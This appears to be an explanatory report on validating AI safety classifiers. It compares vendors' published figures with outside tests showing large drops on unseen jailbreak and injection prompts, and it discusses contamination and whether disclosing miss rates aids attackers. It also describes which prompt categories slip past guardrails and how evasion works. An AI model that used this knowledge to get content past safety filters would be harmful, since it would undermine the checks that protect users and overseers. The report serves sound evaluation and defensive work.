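# Reporting Failed External Validation of AI Safety Classifiers

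## Safety classifiers, internal tests and external validation

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a machine-learning model that labels content as harmful or acceptable so that a larger system can block it, allow it or send it to a person for review. Chatbot makers use guardrails to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Social networks, games and marketplaces use them to screen posts, pictures and listings. A vendor that tests a guardrail on its own data may report much better performance than customers will get on theirs. It may also know about the worse result and leave it out. The question is whether vendors should have to publish both results together.

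### What guardrails do and who depends on them

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to build a guardrail: people collect thousands of pieces of content, label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier isn't given the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, so what it treats as harmful depends on where the examples came from. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy that the customer supplies each time it runs, so the customer can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI says, however, that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

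Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, distinguishes two kinds of chatbot guardrail. An input guard screens the prompt before the chatbot answers, and an output guard screens the answer before the user sees it. The output guard is meant to catch cases such as an image generator turning an innocent request into an inappropriate picture. Some products use both guards and others use only one. Besides blocking a request, a guardrail can log, reroute or escalate it, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper presenting an open multilingual guardrail.

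OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that online platforms run the classifier on new posts as they arrive, in the queue that human moderators review, or in the system that lowers posts' ranking in people's feeds. Large operators use several classifiers in sequence. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss little, then passes only what they flag to a slower reasoning model, so anything they miss never reaches that model.

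Many of the builders are large technology companies. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open guardrails from makers including Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Meta and Alibaba. The buyers are companies that run chatbots or platforms and would rather not train a classifier themselves. Here, "buyers" also includes developers who download free models, because they rely on the published figures just as paying customers do.

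Safety classifiers also affect the people whose words and pictures they screen, who have no part in buying them. Platforms in the European Union must file an explanation of their moderation decisions in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Over a recent 180-day period, it recorded 3.8 billion explanations, and software made 43 percent of the decisions with no person involved. Many concerned unsafe products or consumer information, so these figures cover much more than dangerous speech. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, platforms reversed their decisions in about 30 percent of 165 million appeals over two years. This isn't the overall error rate, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and the figure mixes human and automated decisions. A single mistake can still be serious for the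 person affected. In the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Instagram users described losing their accounts after Meta wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual abuse.

### The basic measures

A guardrail can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a harmful item, or it can flag a harmless one. Each mistake has its own rate:

- **True-positive rate** = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items. Many papers call this recall.
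- **False-positive rate** = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items. Some papers report its complement, specificity, the share of harmless items that get through.

Most classifiers produce a score for each item, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful items, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse. Artificial Analysis suggests that operators of a consumer chat service might tolerate a few misses to avoid annoying legitimate users, while operators of a child-safety tool might accept many false alarms because a single miss could be unacceptable.

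Vendors like to report a single number, chosen from several possible metrics. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly. It is a poor guide when harm is rare because, according to a Google machine-learning course, a model that never flags anything scores 99 percent if 1 percent of items are positive. F1 avoids this problem by combining the true-positive rate, also called recall, with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower value when they are far apart.

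AUC, the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. That makes it useful for comparing models, but a customer has to run the guardrail at a particular threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more of the harmless items cross the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which examines guardrails left unchanged while the model underneath them changes, therefore reports the two error rates at the fixed threshold as well as the AUC. It calls this pair of rates the operating point.

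### One guardrail, two tests

In a hypothetical example, a vendor tests its guardrail on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items from the same sources as the training data. Someone then runs the guardrail at the same threshold on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items from a platform that played no part in its development.

| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
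| Harmless items flagged | 20 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| True-positive rate | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 76% |
| Precision | 97.9% | 88.2% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

A buyer who sees only the first column expects the guardrail to miss 5 percent of harmful items and wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless ones. On the second platform, it misses 40 percent and wrongly flags 8 percent. Chance does not explain gaps this large, since with 1,000 harmful items the sampling error on the 60 percent figure is only about three points either way.

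Adjusting the threshold will not fix the guardrail either. Raising it to bring false alarms on the new platform back down to 2 percent cannot add to the 600 harmful items caught and would probably lose some of them. Lowering it to catch more would add to the 80 false alarms. Because both rates have worsened, the guardrail is less able to tell harmful from harmless items on this material.

Test sets that are half harmful also overstate the share of flagged messages that would be harmful in use, because real traffic is mostly harmless. Artificial Analysis puts the toxic share of ToxicChat, a public dataset of prompts that people typed into a chatbot demo, at roughly 7 percent. Suppose the buyer handles 100,000 messages a day in that proportion, 7,000 harmful and 93,000 harmless. At the vendor's rates, the guardrail would catch 6,650 harmful messages, miss 350 and wrongly flag 1,860 harmless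 ones. At the external rates, it would catch 4,200, miss 2,800 and wrongly flag 7,440. The share of flagged messages that are harmful would therefore be little more than one in three, rather than the nearly four in five implied by the vendor's rates.

Headline F1 scores can mislead when test sets contain different shares of harmful items. By the same calculation, with the vendor's own error rates unchanged, F1 drops from 0.96 on the balanced test to 0.86 on the 7 percent mix because harmful items are rarer. A lower F1 on outside data may therefore mean very little unless the tester also reports the two error rates.

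### Internal tests, external validation and distribution shift

Much of this vocabulary comes from medical statistics. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, define internal validation as testing a model on the same population it was developed on, for instance by holding back part of the data. External validation uses new patients, usually from another place or a later time. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, add that the outside data must be relevant to the model's intended use, and that the tester must apply the model without refitting it. For a guardrail, the outside data might come from another platform, another language or a younger set of users.

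Whether a test is internal or external does not depend on who runs it, since a vendor can carry out an external validation and an outsider can rerun an internal test. A public dataset may also come from the vendor. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard beyond its in-house set, it used ToxicChat and a moderation dataset that OpenAI itself had released in 2022. Companies can also cite in-house figures with little of this detail. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta answered criticism from its own staff by citing tests in which its newer AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. The staff had complained that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, so a reader would want to know which languages the tests covered.

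Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a classifier and the data it is later used on. Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons to expect it in medicine, and each has a fairly close parallel in guardrails.

Part of a drop in performance on outside data can come from differences between populations that make the test harder. In one cited study, 104 models for cardiovascular disease had a median AUC of 0.76 on their development data and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from testing on people who were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

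Researchers trained a model to find hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When they compared patients matched on personal characteristics and on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from clues about how the hospital handled the patient. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns of a similar shortcut in guardrails: if a language or script appears in training mainly as a disguise for attacks, the classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of harm. People also disagree about the labels. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that existing safety datasets use inconsistent categories, which leaves it unclear how far guardrails generalise beyond narrow tests. Harsh and colleagues found one guardrail that caught every harmful prompt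 in one public dataset but only 55 percent in another.

The third reason is that conditions change over time. A model that accurately predicted deaths from heart surgery in one decade can overestimate them in the next, as patients and care change. The slang, news and types of fraud in a safety classifier's inputs presumably change faster.

Distribution shift can happen without anyone trying to fool the classifier, whereas evasion is deliberate. SecurityWeek, reporting on a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes evasion as altering an input to change the system's response. Teenagers using slang that the training data lacked are a case of distribution shift, while a user who misspells a threat to get it past the filter is evading. An evasion trick can become ordinary traffic if enough people copy it. The two still need separate tests, because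 a score on attack prompts depends on how hard the attackers tried and is a poor guide to how the guardrail will handle ordinary messages. The external test in the example above uses ordinary content.

### When a lower score counts as a failure

An external result counts as a failure only if it misses a standard, however far the score has fallen from the internal test. If the vendor in the example had promised a true-positive rate of at least 90 percent and a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent, the external result would fail on both counts. If it had promised at least 55 percent and at most 10 percent, the same result would pass despite the 35-point drop. Conversely, a guardrail that drops from 91 to 89 percent fails a 90 percent standard, though hardly any customer would notice the difference.

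Pass marks can be arbitrary. Van Calster and colleagues object to researchers declaring a model validated because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, and say that such criteria "lack scientific underpinning". *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* compares each guardrail with its own earlier performance, and counts it as damaged if an update at least doubles or at least halves its false-positive rate. A predeclared gate goes further by fixing the pass mark, the test data and the analysis before anyone runs the test. Where nobody has stated a pass mark, this report uses "failed external validation" to mean a result well below the internal one. Deciding what counts as "well below" takes judgement, and is harder for a fall from 95 to 91 percent than for one from 95 to 60.

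### The question and four answers

Suppose the vendor in the example knows the results in both columns of the table and advertises 96.5 percent accuracy. Should it have to publish the external result beside that figure?

One option is for a legislature or regulator to require vendors to report failed external validations wherever they publish the headline metric. The rule would have to specify which tests count, and whether it covers tests that outsiders run and the vendor only learns about.

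Another option is to rely on voluntary norms. Vendors would disclose failures in model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its intended use, training data and limits. Professional guidelines and customers' expectations would put pressure on vendors to do so. Medicine has such a guideline, TRIPOD, for reporting validation studies. TikTok has for years published a voluntary report on the videos it removes. *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* lists it separately from the report that European law requires.

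Under a third approach, an independent body would examine the guardrail, or the guardrail would have to reach a set pass mark before the vendor could sell it. Artificial Analysis says there is currently no common standard for evaluating guardrails. Its own comparison is one example of outside testing. It ran the analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guardrails were among those compared, and says it worked independently.

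The last answer is for each buyer to do its own testing. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation study before a clinical model is used in a new place, because good results elsewhere don't guarantee that it will work there. A platform would do the equivalent by labelling a sample of its own traffic and running the guardrail on it before signing the contract. They cite a rule of thumb that such a study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 7 percent of messages were toxic, as in ToxicChat, the platform would need to label about 1,400 to 2,900 messages.

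## What guardrail vendors report and what outside tests found

Buyers usually look at what a guardrail's maker has published before testing the guardrail on their own traffic. Five guardrails that anyone can download show how much the published information varies: Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Outsiders have checked some of the makers' figures, with mixed results.

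### What the four makers publish

Alibaba's Qwen team puts a chart of F1 scores on the first page of its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The largest version of Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 across seven public sets of English prompts, all built by other organisations, against 87.0 for its closest rival, PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard labels content safe, unsafe or controversial, and the operator can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The 90.0 average uses whichever mode scored better on each dataset. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, both below PolyGuard. The team explains the per-dataset choice of mode in a note under the results table, but not in the caption of the first-page chart.

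The team's reason is that the datasets define harmful content differently. Strict mode suits datasets with harsh labels, and loose mode those with lenient labels. A customer could likewise match the mode to its own rules, but would have to choose before knowing which mode would score better.

The Qwen team also built some of the tests. On Chinese prompts, Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by an average of 16.7 points across three test sets. One is the team's own collection on politically sensitive topics, where Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 and PolyGuard 48.3. Without that set, the average lead is about five points.

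IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, a model card from April 2026, labels its safety results "out-of-distribution", which few vendors do. The average F1 is 0.79, down from 0.81 for the previous version in the same table. The summary at the top of the card makes this drop less clear by listing safety last, as "maintained", after several improvements. The largest improvement is in checking whether a text follows a list of instructions, where balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive rate and specificity) rose from 0.458 to 0.844. A download page on Ollama, a site that distributes models, credits the guardrail to IBM Research (2026) and shows the fall from 0.81 to 0.79 in the first row of its results.

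IBM has publicised outside tests that went well. In *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM Research announced that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. IBM's best models scored 86 percent, and the best rival scored 82 percent.

Meta relies on its own test set. In *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card, Meta reports that the guardrail catches 69 percent of harmful English responses and wrongly flags 11 percent of harmless ones, for an F1 of 61 percent. Across seven other languages, it catches 43 percent. These figures are modest, and Meta reports both error rates, which a buyer can't work out from an average F1. The card has no results from outside data and no comparison with competitors. Meta says a direct comparison isn't possible because competitors' models typically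 follow different safety policies. But in *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the card for an earlier version, Meta compared the guardrail with OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported a result on XSTest, a public dataset.

An internal test can also be harder than an external one. The Qwen team ran Llama Guard 4 on seven sets of English responses and measured an average F1 of 67.5, higher than the 61 Meta reported from its own test. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different material and different shares of harmful items, but Meta's test doesn't seem to have overstated the model's performance.

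Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a smaller classifier that detects attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions. Its developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, gives no performance figures and refers readers to a separate model card. The page also recommends training the classifier further on data from the customer's own application.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) first reports that the larger model scored 46.3 percent on an internal test. OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The next table gives F1 scores of 82.9 percent on OpenAI's own 2022 dataset and 79.3 percent on ToxicChat. The two tables measure different things, so they don't show that the model does better on outside data. OpenAI also reports scores in 14 languages, but these come from a general-knowledge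 exam, and OpenAI warns that they don't directly measure how well the model classifies content.

| Guardrail | First figure a reader meets | Who built that test | Results on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts | Other organisations | Yes, on the first page |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 0.844 balanced accuracy at checking instructions | Other organisations | Yes, safety F1 of 0.79, last in the summary |
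| Llama Guard 4 12B | 69% true-positive rate, 11% false-positive rate | Meta | None on the card |
| Prompt Guard 2 | None on the developer page | – | None on the developer page |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% accuracy across several policies | OpenAI | Yes, in the second table |

None of these headline figures comes with comparable internal and external results or a passing threshold. IBM's safety table has only external results, Meta's has only internal ones, and OpenAI uses different metrics for the two. Even when a vendor has been fairly open, a buyer therefore can't measure any drop in performance between internal and external tests or check the figure against a stated standard.

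### Young's test of ten guardrails

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025), at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tried to measure such a drop from outside. Young ran 1,445 prompts once through each of ten downloadable guardrails. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safety rules) and ordinary conversations. Young created the other 145 for the study. A program sorted the guardrails' replies into "refuse", "allow" or unreadable.

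Qwen3Guard-8B came first overall, with 85.3 percent accuracy. It scored 91.0 percent on the public prompts and 33.8 percent on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop of the nine guardrails compared, falling 6.5 points from 56.2 to 49.7 percent. Young concluded that all the guardrails got substantially worse on unseen prompts and that the public scores may reflect contamination, meaning that the training data included test material or something close to it. Young also concluded that buyers should care more about generalisation than about overall accuracy.

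Accuracy is a poor way to compare a guardrail's performance on these two sets because they contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, while the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless. (Young's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total, but the published accuracy figures fit the total.) A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 38 percent on the public set and 7 percent on the new one, and this 31-point drop would come entirely from the different mix of prompts.

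Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, so we can work out roughly how many it caught in each set. The only unknown is how it handled the ten harmless new prompts, so the ranges below cover every possible result on those. Unreadable replies count as errors.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | Harmless got wrong, both sets |
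|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |

The different mix of prompts explains very little of Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy, because the model caught about nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about one in three new ones. Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points, far smaller than the drop. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but the mix explains nearly all of that, since the model caught about one harmful prompt in five on both sets. It was weak on both, so Young's claim that every guardrail got substantially worse doesn't hold for it.

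Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had a small drop, but it caught only about half the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new kinds of attack are likely. But another IBM model, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, caught about as many of the new prompts and far more of the public ones, with about a third as many mistakes on harmless prompts. A buyer who ranked guardrails by the size of the drop would pick the worse of the two IBM models. Vendors should publish both results, not just the difference.

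Young reports that the Granite 3.2 model correctly flagged 49.9 percent of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5 percent. The remaining 38 percent or so appear to be replies with no readable verdict. Young also found that the model answered the prompt like a chatbot, instead of labelling it, in 11.1 percent of cases, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6 percent. IBM had warned in *Granite Guardian* (2024) that its models must be used only with a prescribed template and could otherwise produce harmful output. Young used prompts written for each model, but it isn't clear how closely they followed IBM's template, so the test setup may have caused some of the failure.

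The wording of the template around a prompt can affect a guardrail's accuracy. Young ran five of the guardrails with seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by no more than one percentage point, while that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 percent. A vendor told that its guardrail failed an outside test could reasonably ask which template the tester used.

### Whether the drop shows contamination

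Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's result, but Young accepts that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may just have been harder, since Young designed them to be less openly harmful than the public ones. A guardrail could do worse on them even if it had never seen the public prompts in training.

Qwen3Guard led on the public prompts but fell behind both Granite models on the new ones, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. If the new set had been equally harder for every model, the ranking should have stayed roughly the same. The change suggests that Qwen3Guard was unusually well suited to the public prompts, perhaps because it had trained on similar examples. It could also mean that Alibaba's definition of harm differs more from Young's than IBM's does.

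Some of Young's labels are open to dispute. One category contains ten borderline prompts, and the published examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Many operators would want that question answered. The guardrails let through 88 percent of the prompts in this category, which Young counts as misses. Young reports very high agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that the labellers applied the same rule, but a customer may apply a different one.

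Showing contamination directly would require searching the training data for the test prompts or close copies. The Qwen team describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some of which language models wrote by expanding on a smaller set of starting prompts. This process could unintentionally add near-copies of well-known test questions. Someone without access to the training data could instead write new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and difficulty. A large drop in performance on the new prompts would be much harder to attribute to something other than contamination.

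*GuardNet* (2026), a paper presenting a competing classifier, reports a more extreme example. ProtectAI's second-generation detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a dataset published after the detector's release. An F1 of zero means that it didn't correctly flag any harmful prompts. ProtectAI built the detector to catch attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions, whereas JailbreakBench consists largely of plain harmful requests, which may explain the failure.

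Young's study also uses JailbreakBench, as an example of public data that guardrails may already have trained on. Because a dataset is new only to models that predate it, a vendor claiming an external result on a public dataset would need to say when it collected its training data and how it checked for overlap. *GuardNet* does something like this for its own classifier, stating that the near-perfect score came from data with some overlap and reporting a much lower AUC of 0.747 on the unseen prompts.

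### Larger benchmarks from 2026

Chance affects results from larger test sets less than it affects results from Young's 145 prompts. But the larger sets don't necessarily have better labels, and the people running the tests often have a commercial interest of their own.

Harsh and colleagues at Domyn, an AI company, tested 14 guardrails from other makers on 79,331 samples. Llama Guard 4 caught 33 percent of the harmful samples, less than half the rate Meta reports for English. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25 percent, although OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9 percent for it on ToxicChat.

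These apparent failures of external validation need careful interpretation because most of the benchmark's labels are based on scores from another automated classifier, Perspective API. Those scores come with RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset that supplies about 85 percent of the samples, including all the harmless ones. Harsh and colleagues treated any score above 0.5 as harmful. For most of the benchmark, then, a guardrail's score largely measures how often it agrees with Perspective API.

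The results also depend heavily on what each guardrail is meant to catch. Llama Guard 4 caught 81 percent of violent content but only 12 percent of profanity and 19 percent of harassment. Meta's list of 14 hazard categories doesn't include profanity or general harassment, so much of the shortfall is in content that Llama Guard isn't meant to flag. This supports Meta's complaint about comparisons across policies, but the figure is still useful to a buyer. A children's games company that needs to block swearing and bullying would learn from it that Llama Guard 4 is a poor fit, which it couldn't learn from the 69 percent on Meta's card. The gpt-oss-safeguard result is harder to interpret because the model applies whatever policy the tester writes.

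Qwen3Guard's result depended heavily on one decision by the testers. Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as harmful, which gave the 4-billion-parameter version a true-positive rate of 84 percent, the highest of the 14. Had they counted the label as harmless, the model would have caught 47 percent of the harmful samples and ranked tenth. But with the label counted as harmful, it also wrongly flagged about 46 percent of the harmless samples. Harsh and colleagues rank by true-positive rate because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm, but few consumer services could block nearly half of their harmless messages.

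Artificial Analysis, which worked in partnership with NVIDIA, published every prompt it used to run the guardrails, so anyone can check its set-up. Its 7,232 test prompts come from ToxicChat, WildGuardTest and XSTest, which count equally towards the final score. All three datasets have been public since 2023 or 2024, and the Qwen team used them in its own report. The comparison is therefore useful for checking vendors' arithmetic and set-up, but it can't measure how the guardrails would do on material their makers had no chance to see.

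Mo and colleagues, from the University of California, Davis, and 2077.AI, built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories. They concluded that a single all-purpose guardrail struggles because different kinds of harm require different dividing lines between acceptable and unacceptable. They also propose their own guardrail, RouteGuard, which has separate parts for separate threats, and report that it does better on outside data. They therefore had a reason to look for weaknesses in all-purpose guardrails, though that doesn't make the benchmark wrong.

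A direct competitor ran the harshest of these tests on IBM. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) presents a small classifier and compares it with IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. The paper reports that, on 532 harmless items from the public dataset BeaverTails, the IBM model wrongly flagged 54.9 percent and the competitor's own classifier wrongly flagged 47.4 percent. IBM's model card gives the 3.3 model an F1 of 0.84 on BeaverTails. The two results can both be right because F1 does not count the harmless items that a guardrail correctly lets through, so a high score is compatible with many false alarms.

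In Young's study, the same IBM model wrongly flagged only 12 percent of harmless prompts. Most of the harmless prompts in that study were ordinary conversations, whereas BeaverTails deals mainly with sensitive subjects. Either figure would be misleading without the name of the dataset. If the rule were only to publish "the false-positive rate," a vendor could choose the easier kind of harmless material.

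### Whether publishing failures helps attackers

A vendor might object that publishing what a guardrail misses would tell people how to get harmful requests past it. This worry is serious if the vendor has to publish the prompts that worked, but less so if it publishes only the share of harmful requests the guardrail missed in each category.

Young took roughly this approach, reporting error rates by category but withholding the detailed templates for the new prompts, although an appendix includes a few examples. Before publication, Young also notified organisations that use the guardrails. Withholding the templates means other researchers can't rerun the full test or check all 135 harmful labels. A vendor could reduce that problem by sharing the prompts privately with an independent tester.

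Even published error rates can help attackers. The guardrails got 96.8 percent of answers wrong in the worst category, so an attacker who reads that figure knows which category to try first. Young replies that skilled attackers probably use similar methods already and that defenders need the information to fix the problem. That is plausible, but the study offers no evidence on how much attackers already know.

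Secrecy probably achieves little for downloadable guardrails. Hugging Face, which hosts Meta's Llama Guard 4, counted more than 76,000 downloads of it in one month. Anyone with a copy can try as many prompts as they like without Meta knowing. A company that runs its guardrail as an online service can watch for suspicious testing and change the filter, so it would have a better case for grouping results into broad categories or delaying publication until it has fixed a particular weakness.

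Much of the information buyers need is of little use to an attacker. Knowing that a guardrail has a high false-positive rate doesn't help anyone get harmful content through. Neither does knowing that it caught 95 percent of harmful messages on the vendor's data and 60 percent on another platform's. Some vendors already publish more sensitive figures. Meta discloses the 43 percent true-positive rate in languages other than English. OpenAI tested how gpt-oss-safeguard responds to jailbreaks when used as a chatbot, and published the results by type of harm without the prompts. For example, the smaller model avoided unsafe answers 91.6 percent of the time on non-violent crime.

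### Whether contracts forbid publication

Outside tests help other buyers only if the tester is free to publish them. Some database companies have long used licence terms, known as DeWitt clauses, that forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. A guardrail vendor could do the same.

The downloadable guardrails don't appear to ban users from publishing test results. Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian 4.1 and gpt-oss-safeguard all use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict this, though OpenAI adds a usage policy for its model. The licence for Meta's Llama Guard 4 doesn't ban it either, but requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy. Under that licence, Meta also supplies the model "as is", and users are solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. They therefore bear most of the risk of a bad result and have good reason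 to want to see other people's tests.

Guardrails that companies offer only as an online service are harder to assess. Young left out OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's classifiers, citing terms of service that restrict adversarial testing. Such restrictions prevent some tests from being run, even if the contract would allow the results to be published. They evidently don't prevent every kind of test, because Artificial Analysis included OpenAI's moderation service in its published comparison. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many forbid publication. A disclosure rule that relied on customers to report failures would have to override any contract terms that prevent such reports.

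## Testing on datasets left out of training

Young could not tell whether Qwen3Guard had been trained on the public test prompts, because only Alibaba can search the training data. A researcher who trains the classifier can check this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to spot malicious prompts and measured how much worse they did on a dataset left out of training. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and published the paper at a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

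### How the method works

The usual internal test is cross-validation. The tester pools all the data, shuffles it and splits it into equal parts, often five. With five parts, the tester trains the classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. Each test prompt is new to the classifier, but the training data usually include thousands of others from the same dataset.

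Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the data by source instead:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Put that dataset back, set the next one aside and start again.

For a collection of datasets D₁, D₂ and so on, the formula is:

**Left-out score for dataset i** = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric can be accuracy or any other measure. Cross-validation uses the same formula with a random fifth of the pooled data in place of Dᵢ.

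Researchers who study distribution shift have used this method for years. Fomin applied it to classifiers of malicious prompts, whose developers mostly hadn't used it.

Each round trains a new classifier, so the scores measure how well a way of building a guardrail works, not how well the finished product does, which the vendor would normally train on all the datasets. The test requires the training data, so a vendor can run it but a buyer can't. Each round takes minutes for a simple classifier, but Fomin accepts that retraining a large guardrail once per dataset could be impractical.

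### Fomin's results

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The datasets cover plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an e-mail, document or web page that a chatbot reads for its user. The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a single score from the numbers inside a language model as it processes a prompt. Fomin built probes on four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models.

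On Llama, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets, so the chance that a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. The probe's AUC was above 0.99 under cross-validation on all four models, and its drop on left-out datasets ranged from 8.0 points on Gemma to 16.5 points on the smaller Qwen model.

Fomin calculated these AUCs by pooling the scores from every round. Each round has its own classifier, and if the classifiers' scales differ, pooling could lower the AUC even when each classifier ranks its own test prompts well. AUCs calculated within a single dataset avoid this problem. They ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so at least some of the failures are real.

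Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison for each one on the Llama probe:

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
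| enron | Ordinary office e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset. The deepset test has only 116 prompts, too few to distinguish its small gap from chance. The four large gaps are each based on thousands of prompts.

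The average across all the left-out datasets was 81.8 percent, but some results were far lower. The probe caught 90.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8 percent of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. A vendor also could not predict its probe's weak spot from another vendor's results. The Llama probe caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. A vendor that publishes an average over left-out datasets should therefore publish the worst result beside it.

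Zenity had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drop, since it occurred in Fomin's own classifiers. The paper's comparison with other companies' guardrails warrants more caution. According to the introduction, Fomin's probe beats Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks when both have the same false-positive rate. But in the appendix, with both at a 0.4 percent false-positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3 percent of those attacks and Fomin's probe caught 20.5 percent.

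### How a classifier learns the source instead of the harm

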